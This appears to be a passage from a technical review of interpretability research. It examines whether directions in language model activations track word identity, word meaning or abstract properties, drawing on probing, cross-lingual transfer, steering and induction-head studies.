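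Truth can also be readable in two tasks without sharing a direction. In statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so truth was readable there, but the probe for short lists mostly missed it. When Poulis and colleagues added the instruction "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to the old ones.

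### When each word carries the property in its own way

Between a property that has one direction for all words and a property that the model doesn't represent, there is a third possibility: each word may carry the property in its own way. Houghton and colleagues measured this with the decomposition that the opening section described briefly. For a word i used in grammatical class c, the average activation is

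M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" share, and β(c) is what verbs share. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever is left, such as something specific to "walk" as a verb.

A two-dimensional example shows why the interaction matters. Suppose the step from noun to verb is (2, 1) for "walk" and (2, −1) for "run". The shared class direction is then (1, 0), and a probe that uses it works for both words. The second coordinate also separates the noun and verb uses of "walk", but a probe that relies on it swaps the noun and verb labels for "run".

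Houghton and colleagues applied the decomposition to 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. These are the ranges over six models at the deepest layer.

| Property | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The shares leave out differences between individual sentences, which make up more than half of the variation among tokens. At the input embeddings, which ignore context, the interaction is below 1%. Both the interaction and the shared class part grow with depth, so context adds a general signal for "verb" as well as a signal specific to each word.

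The word-specific part is enough to identify the class. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a separate probe for each word. In the larger Pythia model, these probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 0.94 accuracy and subjects from objects with 0.84, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled labels. Similarly, a happiness probe trained on "happy" in both happy and unhappy texts could learn a difference that holds only for that word. It would pass a test on new sentences containing "happy" but might fail on sentences containing "glad".

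Some of this structure may come from the network rather than from language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class combined additively. Nonlinear networks still developed a very small but detectable interaction between the two in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### Paraphrases against look-alikes

All of these tests follow one direction or one property. Rizwan and colleagues asked whether wording or meaning dominates the activations as a whole. The success rate at layer l is the share of N triplets of anchor a, paraphrase p and distractor d that pass the test given in the opening section:

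SR(l) = (1/N) Σ 1[ Dₗ(a, p) < min { Dₗ(a, d), Dₗ(p, d) } ]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the distances were random, the rate would be one in three. D is the distance between activations scaled to length one, either averaged over all tokens or taken at the last token.

The harder of their two datasets has 4,752 triplets of image captions. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." The paraphrase reverses the order of the two clauses, and in the distractor the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. The anchor and the distractor contain the same words, so their averaged input embeddings are identical. A model can pass only if its layers represent who does what to which object.

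Wording affected the distances at every layer in every model. Success rates with averaged activations often dipped around the middle layers and recovered later, while last-token rates stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Models trained to follow instructions performed like their base versions up to about the middle layers, then improved faster. On the captions, failures remained common even in the upper layers.

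Rizwan and colleagues then measured how well the exact token could be read at each layer. They used a linear probe to map a token's activation into the space of input embeddings, then compared the result with every token in the vocabulary. Accuracy started high, fell to its lowest in the middle layers, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. Performance on a large benchmark of tasks such as text classification and retrieval also dipped in the middle layers. Both wording and meaning were therefore harder to read at about 40 to 60% of the depth than in the layers on either side.

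This contradicts the idea that word information fades as meaning takes its place. It also seems to conflict with the middle-layer peaks that Jeong and colleagues, among others, found for single directions. The results may differ because of how they were measured, since a clear signal along one direction can have little effect on the distance between whole vectors. A few very large coordinates could also dominate these distances. Houghton and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to prevent this. Repeating the triplet test with rescaled activations would show whether the dip remains.

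Wording distorted the distances most where the token itself was hardest to read. This can happen because two texts that share nearly all their words enter the network as nearly the same input, and they tend to stay close unless some layer amplifies the difference. They can stay close even if no layer keeps the words in a form that a linear probe can read.

The test also included embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They were almost perfect on the easier dataset, which consists of factual prompts. On the captions, they did well when the main object changed, but poorly when only a colour, a size or a relation between objects changed.

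The near-perfect result may itself depend on shared words. In one factual triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor, including the rare name, while the distractor shares only two. A method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones would choose the paraphrase. Researchers who use triplets should run a word-only baseline and keep the triplets it gets wrong.

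### Rewording also makes text less typical

A direction may fail on reworded text because it depended on the old words, or because the model finds the new text harder to understand. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, machine translation and the inverted word order of Yoda, a character in *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual the results were by their perplexity:

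perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version, so the probes did not have to rely on a direction learned from the original wording. On simple statements, the AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell on three other datasets, and at a similar rate in most of the ten models they tested. Negating the statements did not lower the AUROC. This fits the results of Poulis and colleagues, because a retrained probe can use whatever direction separates negated statements, even if it is the reverse of the one for affirmative statements.

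The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B. This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that larger Llama models generalise better across negation, because a model can use the same direction for affirmative and negated statements and still separate true from false poorly when the text is full of typos.

Haller and colleagues infer that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to the training data. But they also asked the models directly whether the statements were true, and on the simple statements these answers deteriorated faster than the probes did. If a model can no longer interpret a garbled sentence, even an abstract truth direction would fail. Perplexity doesn't capture every such difficulty, since translation lowered the AUROC without making the text measurably less typical.

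A researcher can estimate how much of a drop in a probe's performance comes from unusual text by adding control texts that are equally unusual but keep the words that signal the concept. Suppose a happiness probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the original texts, 0.80 on paraphrases without the original emotion words, and 0.88 on texts that keep those words but have the same perplexity as the paraphrases. The AUROC falls by 0.15 on the paraphrases and by 0.07 on the control texts, so about half of the drop occurs even when the emotion words are kept.

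More natural paraphrases would reduce the problem, but Haller and colleagues note that they are hard to produce automatically. They also tend to keep more of the original words. In one of Rizwan and colleagues' triplets, "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" becomes "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes." The paraphrase is stiffer than the original but still keeps six of the original's nine words.

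## Does a direction shared across languages show abstraction?

Paraphrases often keep many of the original words, but a translation replaces almost all of them. "She was happy about the letter" and "Estaba feliz por la carta" have no word in common. A direction that tracks only the token "happy" therefore can't separate happy Spanish texts from unhappy ones. If a direction found in English does separate them, and the Spanish texts share no names, numbers or spellings with the English ones, it must track something other than the English words.

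### How to compare languages layer by layer

The most direct test is to train a probe in one language and use it in another:

1. Translate all the texts, and keep every version of a text on the same side of the split between training and test data.
2. At each layer, find the direction from the English training texts.
3. Score the Spanish test texts along it, using activations from the same layer.
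4. Repeat this for every pair of languages, and plot the results next to those for training and testing in the same language.

The score should depend only on how the Spanish texts rank among themselves. Activations also carry information about which language a text is in, and this can shift all the Spanish scores by the same amount. If m is a language's average activation, the shift along the direction d is

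d · (m(Spanish) − m(English))

Such a shift doesn't change the AUROC, and subtracting each language's average first removes it.

Another comparison needs no labels for a concept. A researcher takes N sentences with their translations and checks whether a sentence is closer to its own translation than to other sentences in that language:

gap(l) = average of cos(eᵢ, sᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

where eᵢ and sᵢ are the activations of sentence i in English and Spanish at layer l, and j is a different sentence. The subtraction is necessary because a few very large coordinates can give any two sentences a high cosine.

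Researchers can make a similar comparison with sparse autoencoder features. They list the features active anywhere in a text, do the same for its translation, and divide the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If each version activates 200 features and 100 of them are the same, the overlap is 100/300, or one third. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated texts in the same two languages, since some features are active on almost any text.

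One can also build vectors for many concepts in each language and check whether the cosines among the English vectors match those among the Spanish ones. As with comparisons between layers, a match doesn't imply that a concept has the same direction in both languages.

### Evidence for a shared middle region

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, tested how well linear probes transfer between languages on about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, each in 21 languages. The probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict how hard a problem is for people. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty at the best layer for each pair of languages, and the average of those layer numbers.

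| Model | Layers | Correlation, same language | Correlation, other language | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 0.771 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14 | 9 |

Probes transfer best to other languages from layers earlier than the ones where they work best within a single language. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the layer that works best within one language lowers the correlation in other languages by 0.177, while choosing the layer that transfers best lowers the correlation within a language by only 0.014. A profile measured in one language would therefore look almost the same at the two depths, even though the direction from the deeper layer works much less well in other languages.

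Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later make it language-specific. However, mathematical problems keep their digits, formulas and symbols in translation, so a probe could transfer well by learning which notation appears in hard problems, or just how long they are. Testing the probes on the notation alone would show how much of the transfer depends on it.

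In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) compared translated sentences with unrelated ones in three 32-layer models. They paired English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, and read the activations at the last token. The gap between translations and unrelated sentences was widest in the middle layers. A sentence and its translation also had the most nearest neighbours in common there, so the languages arranged the sentences in more similar ways. In two-dimensional plots of LLaMA3-8B's activations, the languages moved together towards the middle layers and apart again near the output, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

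They then looked for neurons in the first 20 layers that move activations towards this shared region. Switching off the 1,000 most effective ones, 0.2% of all neurons, sharply reduced the gap between translations and unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. On factual questions that LLaMA3-8B had originally answered fairly well, with average scores of about 0.65, switching off the chosen neurons lowered the score by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean.

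This order is surprising because Italian and Dutch start out closest to English and should need the least help to reach a region shared with it. The neurons may therefore contribute to question answering in other ways, so the drop in scores is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the change in the gap.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how much the active features overlap between translations of the same text and found the most overlap in the middle layers. A follow-up in *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that the overlap increases with the length of the text. This might be because longer texts activate more features unrelated to their content, or because the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text.

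To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Anthropic describes both results as preliminary, but they suggest that later activations contain more information specific to the paragraph. This information could be the meanings of the paragraph's words, however. In either language, a paragraph about earthquakes usually contains several words related to earthquakes before its last sentence.

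### How sharing develops during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tracked how neurons shared across languages develop in BLOOM-560M. This multilingual model has 24 layers and public checkpoints from different stages of training. For each of 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake", they collected sentences with and without that meaning and translated them. They then ranked the feed-forward neurons in each language by how well their activity separated the two groups.

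Before training, the 500 best neurons for a concept were most concentrated in the first layer, because an untrained model can only use the words themselves. This concentration was stronger after 1,000 training steps but had weakened by step 100,000, when two new peaks had formed in the second half of the model. Languages mostly used different neurons in the early layers but shared many in layers 10 to 17. Over the whole model, any two languages eventually shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons.

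This is good evidence that the model learned to connect words across languages, but weaker evidence of abstraction, because every positive sentence contains a word with the chosen meaning. Riemenschneider and Frank also represent each sentence by a neuron's highest activity at any token. A neuron that responds only to the words "earthquake" and "terremoto" would therefore get an excellent score in both languages.

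A feature that is active in several languages may not have the same effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features each in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that recurred in four translation settings. When the researchers changed the features' activity one at a time, only one feature in each model improved translation in most of the 23 language combinations. The other 21 might still contribute jointly, but the experiment didn't test this.

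### Evidence that sharing begins earlier

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found that colour representations share much of their structure across languages even at the input embeddings, where we would expect little sharing if it showed abstraction. They used descriptions that people had written in ten languages, such as "dark green" and "verde oscuro", and averaged the activations over each description. For each language, they computed how similar the descriptions of every two colours were, then compared these patterns between languages on a scale where 1 means identical.

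| Model | Input embeddings | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In all six models, the languages agree more at the input embeddings than at the middle or last layer, although the decline isn't always steady. No layer has processed the descriptions at the embedding stage, so the agreement there must come from the embeddings of their words. English descriptions average about two words, so later layers also have little context to process.

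The shared pattern is also a poor match for how people see colours. Loyola and colleagues compared the models with a colour space designed to match human perception and found agreement of only 0 to about 0.2. Agreement was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". Languages can therefore share a pattern that reflects how people use colour words more than how the colours look.

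Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, also found the most sharing fairly early. They sorted the token activations from English and Mandarin text into clusters, without assuming that each concept has a direction. For 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, they then calculated the shares p of each sentence's tokens that belong to each cluster c, and added up what the two sentences have in common:

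shared mass = Σ min(p(c, English), p(c, Mandarin))

They repeated the calculation after shuffling the Mandarin sentences. The first two columns of numbers are averages over all layers, and layer 0 is the first layer.

| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Largest difference | Layer of largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.004 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 2 |
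| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.101 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.082 | 10 |

Most of the sharing does not depend on the sentences' meaning. In the Qwen models, shuffled pairs of unrelated sentences have 80 to 86% as much in common as translations do, perhaps because of punctuation and sentence structure. Qwen3-32B shares the most between the languages before this baseline is subtracted, but the difference between its translations and shuffled pairs is the smallest of the three Qwen models. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, translations have almost no more in common than shuffled pairs do. In the Llama and Qwen models, the difference is greatest within the first quarter of the layers.

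Sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B show a similar pattern. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found that features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Features shared by 2 to 8 languages and features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. But they counted only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in at least one language. A feature that is active in nearly every text can hardly separate happy texts from unhappy ones. The result therefore describes how the model handles languages in general, and features for particular concepts may be concentrated in other layers.

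### Why the studies disagree about depth

Studies disagree about whether sharing across languages appears in early or middle layers, and much of this disagreement may come from which tokens they read. Civelli and colleagues, like Tezuka and Inoue, read the last token, where sharing can appear only after attention has brought in content from earlier tokens. Loyola and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so word meanings counted from the earliest layers. Specht and colleagues sorted every token separately, so their measure can also pick up shared word meanings in early layers.

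Probes trained to recognise the language itself show how large this effect can be. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained probes to distinguish five languages in six models. Accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points between the input embeddings and the first layer. Guessing gives 20%, so the probes went from roughly chance to nearly perfect in one layer. In their earlier study, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), the probes read the last token. If the later study did the same, accuracy probably jumped because attention brought information about the other words to that token.

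Riemenschneider and Frank instead probed a randomly chosen token from each sentence to identify its language. In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, accuracy started at 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. The languages therefore became harder to tell apart in much of the region where they shared the most neurons. This supports the idea of a shared middle region, but the probe could still identify the language to some extent at every layer.

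The studies agree more about the last layers, where most find less sharing than at the peak. Since the model has to produce a word in a specific language, this decline is weak evidence about whether its earlier representations are abstract.

### Shared spellings and aligned embeddings

A text and its translation can share tokens. "Terrible" and "horrible", for example, are spelled the same in English and Spanish. In a collection of unhappy texts, a direction that tracks word identity could respond to these words in both languages. Names, digits and brand names also stay the same in translation, even into languages with a different script.

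Riemenschneider and Frank found that neurons were more similar between languages with the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi. But neurons were also very similar among Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one family and use different scripts, so shared tokens can't explain that similarity. To measure the effect of shared tokens in a particular dataset, a researcher can train a word-only baseline on the English texts and apply it to the Spanish ones. The baseline has no information about translation, so any success must come from strings that occur in both languages.

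Word-level meaning is harder to rule out. Models learn similar embeddings for words with similar meanings in different languages, as the colour results suggest and as Ries and colleagues found for emotion terms. Even weak alignment can be enough for transfer. Suppose pleasant and unpleasant English words lie at +1 and −1 along a direction, and their Spanish equivalents at only +0.3 and −0.3. If Spanish texts in each class are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUROC is

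Φ(0.6 / (0.3 · √2)) = 0.92

The direction transfers well but represents only the pleasantness of words. Scherbakov and colleagues' concept vectors, which cover stories in five languages, could generalise for the same reason, since people who admit an error are likely to use a word for "sorry" in any language.

Researchers can check this by running the transfer test on averaged input embeddings. If these already give an AUROC of 0.92, the same result at layer 16 is no evidence of abstraction. If they give 0.6 and layer 16 gives 0.92, the layers have added something, but it may only be the meanings of words that consist of several tokens. Tokenizers often split words in other languages into more pieces than English words, so the model needs more layers to assemble them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that this bias towards English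 forces early layers to specialise in joining pieces. Cross-language agreement can therefore rise towards the middle layers even if the model represents only word meanings there. A better baseline for this case is the set of vectors the model produces when it processes each word by itself.

### Does the model translate into English?

A probe might also transfer because the model turns other languages into English. Earlier research on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, found that when the model worked in another language, its middle layers could already predict the right next word but gave the English version a higher probability than the version in the language of the text. If the model represents "feliz" almost as it represents "happy", a direction that detects the English word will also work in Spanish.

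Some later results fit this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical sentences transferred better from English than from other languages. Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to identify neurons in BLOOM-560M for concepts such as "joy". They set these neurons to their typical activity for the concept and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote in Spanish, but after 400,000 it mostly wrote about the same concepts in English.

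That experiment shows that the neurons were no longer tied to Spanish, but it doesn't show that they had become tied to English, because a model with no prompt still has to produce text in some language, and English was the most common one in its training text. Tezuka and Inoue's results can't settle the question either, because every pair of languages they compared included English, and they defined the centre of the shared region as the average of English and the other language.

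*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* provides a more direct test by training models on different mixtures of languages. It reports the same kind of shared structure when the mixture excludes English. Sharing therefore doesn't require English, although a model trained mostly on English may still rely on it.

Distinctions that English lacks could help test whether a particular model's middle layers represent Spanish text only as English words. Spanish speakers address a friend as "tú" and a stranger as "usted", while English has "you" for both. If the layers represented only the English words, this difference should be hard to detect there, at least in sentences with no other sign of formality.

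### Concepts that differ between languages

The same example shows why a direction can fail to transfer between languages without being lexical. A direction for formal address might work across many Spanish wordings, including sentences where only the verb form reveals it. It could still fail on English translations because they have lost the distinction. By the definition used here, the property is not fully abstract because it doesn't hold across languages, but it is clearly more than a word's identity or meaning.

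Languages can also affect each other's concepts within one model. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models with the same architecture and training method, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They rotated each pair of models' representations to match on 3,000 common English words. Then they compared where 1,000 other English concepts lay on 50 scales, for instance where "wedding dress" lay between red and white.

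The placement of concepts differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different random seeds. This held on average for all eight languages, whether the researchers matched the amount of English or of total training, and whether or not the models had read the same English documents. The extra difference was small at the input embeddings and largest in the middle layers.

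The middle layers also show the most sharing between languages in several studies. A plausible explanation is that the languages influence each other most where they use the same representations. The added language could also change the middle layers in other ways, for example by leaving less capacity for English in such small models. In either case, a shared direction need not be neutral between languages. An English direction for happiness may work in Chinese partly because the model's representation of the English concept has moved towards the Chinese one.

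### Negated and idiomatic translations

If a direction transfers between languages and the texts share no tokens, it can't depend on word identity, but it may still represent word-level meaning. For example, in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors from pairs such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. In each of six models, the vectors for different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82.

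Three sparse autoencoder features show that a shared representation of negation can encode different things. In Gemma-3-4B, a feature at layer 4 was active mainly on the negation words themselves, in all four languages. It comes close to representing the meaning of the word "not", and it would pass a transfer test. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature at layer 13 was active on tokens in negated contexts, such as the "happy" in "not happy". This is a contextual property, although the feature might indicate only that a negation word came earlier. In Qwen3.5-9B, a feature at layer 10 was active on both kinds of token. Because the three features come from different models, their layer numbers don't show that one kind develops into the other.

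For happiness, the test should therefore include translations in which the words and the situation disagree. The researcher finds the direction from ordinary English texts and applies it to three kinds of Spanish text:

- Plain statements: "Estaba contenta" (she was happy) and "Estaba triste" (she was sad).
- Negated statements: "No estaba triste" (she was not sad) and "No estaba contenta" (she was not happy).
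- Idioms: "Estaba como unas castañuelas", literally "she was like castanets", means that she was very cheerful, and "Se le cayó el alma a los pies", literally "her soul fell to her feet", means that her heart sank.

In each pair, the first text should score higher if the direction tracks how the woman feels. The table shows the AUROC to expect from many such pairs.

| Spanish texts | Word identity | Word-level meaning | Abstract property |
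|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.5 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Negated statements | 0.5 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Idioms | 0.5 | about 0.5 | near 1 |

A direction for word-level meaning ranks the negated statements in the wrong order, because "triste" is an unpleasant word and "contenta" a pleasant one. Idioms also help address the possibility that the model translates into English, because a word-for-word translation doesn't make castanets any more cheerful. But a model may have stored the meaning of a common idiom as if it were one long word. Stories that convey the emotion only through events, like the one about the university's letter, avoid this problem.

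Running the test at every layer would show whether the direction changes from tracking word meanings to tracking the reported feeling, much as Poulis and colleagues' truth probes began to work on negated statements only in the middle layers. The researcher should also run the test within English. If the direction tracks the feeling correctly in negated English sentences but not in Spanish ones, the model may represent the feeling differently in each language, or it may be worse at processing Spanish.

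## Does the model use the direction as a word or as a concept?

If the researcher's direction at layer 30 correctly ranks even the negated and idiomatic Spanish texts, it tracks how the woman feels. The model may still not use it, because the residual stream can carry information that no later component reads.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the sparse autoencoder features that a probe relied on with those that affected the model's output. Removing the features in both groups changed the output far more than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's predictions but not the model's behaviour.

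### Steering, removing and swapping

To find out what a direction does, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds the direction, scaled to length one, with a chosen strength α:

h ← h + α d̂

Removing the direction sets the activation's score along it to zero:

h ← h − (d̂ · h) d̂

Swapping, usually called activation patching, copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. A whole activation carries everything the model has stored at that position, so a test of a single direction should copy only the score:

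h ← h + (d̂ · h_source − d̂ · h) d̂

Any large change can disturb the output, so each of these tests needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Suppose the model continues a story in the first test and describes how the woman feels in the others.

| Intervention | If the direction works as a word | If it works as a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to a neutral story | "happy" and phrases that go with it | cheerful events in varied words, in the story's language |
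| Remove it from the story about the university's letter | no change | the model no longer recognises her happiness |
| Copy the score from that story into "She was happy about the letter" | she seems less happy | no change |
| Copy the score from "She was not happy" into "She was happy" | no change | she seems unhappy |

If the model ignores a direction, editing it causes no change in any row, so "no change" in one row is informative only if another row shows an effect. The model may also recover information the researcher removed, because attention in later layers can copy it from tokens she didn't edit. She should edit the activations at every position that could carry the information.

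Steering with a word direction doesn't always make the model repeat the word. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a layer 8 feature of a Gemma 2 model that was active on "primary". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. They also amplified a layer 22 feature that promoted "hair". At moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it wrote "hair hair hair". Features in the first half of the layers mostly matched the tokens they were active on, while those in the last third mostly matched the tokens they promoted. Steering with an early word direction should therefore produce what usually follows the word, while steering with a late one should produce the word itself.

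### Two ways to copy a text

Experiments on copying show that models can use word identity and word meaning separately. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and another "w" appears later in the text. Attention heads called induction heads attend from the second "w" to the "ax" that followed the first, and make "ax" more likely to come next. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call these token induction heads, and also describe concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

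To find them, they wrote prompts with a series of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens and ended with "w". In a second version, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They took each head's output at the last repeated random token, just before "w", and inserted it from the first run into the second. A head that copies one token at a time would help the model predict "w" there. They measured whether it also helped with "ax", one token later:

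score = average of [P("ax" | output inserted) − P("ax" | nothing inserted)]

A head with a high score has passed on information about more than the next token. The ranking of token heads used random tokens in place of words and measured the probability of the next token. Single heads had tiny effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by only 0.0011, so the scores are mainly useful for choosing which heads to remove.

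Token heads tended to attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where the model has combined the word's tokens. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers. Token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if models processed words first and meanings later.

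Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages on ordinary text. They tested the models on a list of ten words followed by a second list that repeated the words, translated them or changed them in some other way. In Llama-2-7b, replacing the outputs of the two kinds of head affected different tasks.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
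|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | hardly affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | hardly affected | much worse |
| Copying English words | hardly affected | hardly affected |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them token by token or as whole words. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it paraphrased the sentence as "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that did the same thing.

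The separation is less clean in other cases. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the paraphrases were poor. Removing concept heads did less damage to translation for single-token words, so token heads may be able to help there. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads correctly chose an earlier passage to copy from even though the tokens leading up to it didn't match the current ones. This behaviour fits two routes, but no heads were removed to establish them.

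To test what concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues copied only the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from one translation prompt into another. The design follows *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), which swapped whole activations between such prompts one layer at a time. The first prompt translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and the second translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. On the second prompt, the model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the copied outputs had changed the meaning of its answer but not the language.

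Another set of heads, whose outputs indicate which task to perform, could do the reverse. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. But the effect depended on the languages. Copying the outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't make the model answer in Italian.

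These "concepts" are the meanings of words and names. The experiments separate word identity from word-level meaning, but they don't show that the heads carry abstract properties. A concept head that copies the meaning of "happy" into Chinese might do the same with the "happy" in "not happy". The paraphrased sentences suggest that the model can preserve more than single words, but the model could also produce the paraphrases by copying word meanings one at a time and filling in the grammar.

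### Words and meanings in the same activation

The same heads can reveal what an activation contains. Each head reads an activation x through one matrix, V, and writes the result back through another, O, so O·V·x is what the head would extract from x. In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

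L = Σ O·V

They built a second matrix from the top 80 token heads and tested both on analogies. If the step from Greece to Athens is the same as the step from China to Beijing, then

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China ≈ L·Beijing

where each name stands for the activation at the word's last token. They counted an answer as correct if the right word was the nearest of all the words in the task. With the concept matrix, accuracy on analogies like this one reached 80%, compared with 47% for the unchanged activations.

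A simple model explains why the matrix could help. Suppose each activation is the sum of a meaning part and a spelling part. The meaning parts fit the analogy perfectly, while the spelling parts all have length s and are at right angles to one another. The result of the calculation still contains the spelling parts of Athens, Greece and China, so its squared distance to Beijing is 4s². If the meaning parts of Beijing and China are a distance D apart, its squared distance to China is D² + 2s². China is therefore nearer than Beijing when D² is less than 2s². A matrix that removes the spelling parts prevents this error.

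The token matrix worked better for changes of spelling or grammatical form, such as

coding − code + dance ≈ dancing

Noun plurals worked with both matrices, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Plural verb forms worked only with the token matrix. Keeping just the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions didn't lower accuracy on the tasks tested, so each kind of information seems to occupy a fairly small subspace.

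Both matrices can take the same activation from the same layer, so a model can represent a word and its meaning at the same depth, and different heads can read different parts of the activation. However, the experiments don't measure how much the two subspaces overlap, and they cover one model and mostly single words after a fixed phrase.

The researcher with the happiness direction could pass it through both matrices and compare the lengths of the results with those for random directions. If the concept matrix preserved the direction unusually well and the token matrix almost erased it, the direction would be available mainly to heads that copy meanings. She would still need the negated texts to test whether it represents more than the meaning of "happy".

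### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that generalise

Opiełka and colleagues found a similar division when they studied relations between words. The vectors that clustered by format, which they call function vectors, come from the heads with the largest effect on the answers. To find those heads, they scrambled a prompt's examples of a relation, such as "hot" followed by "cold". They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

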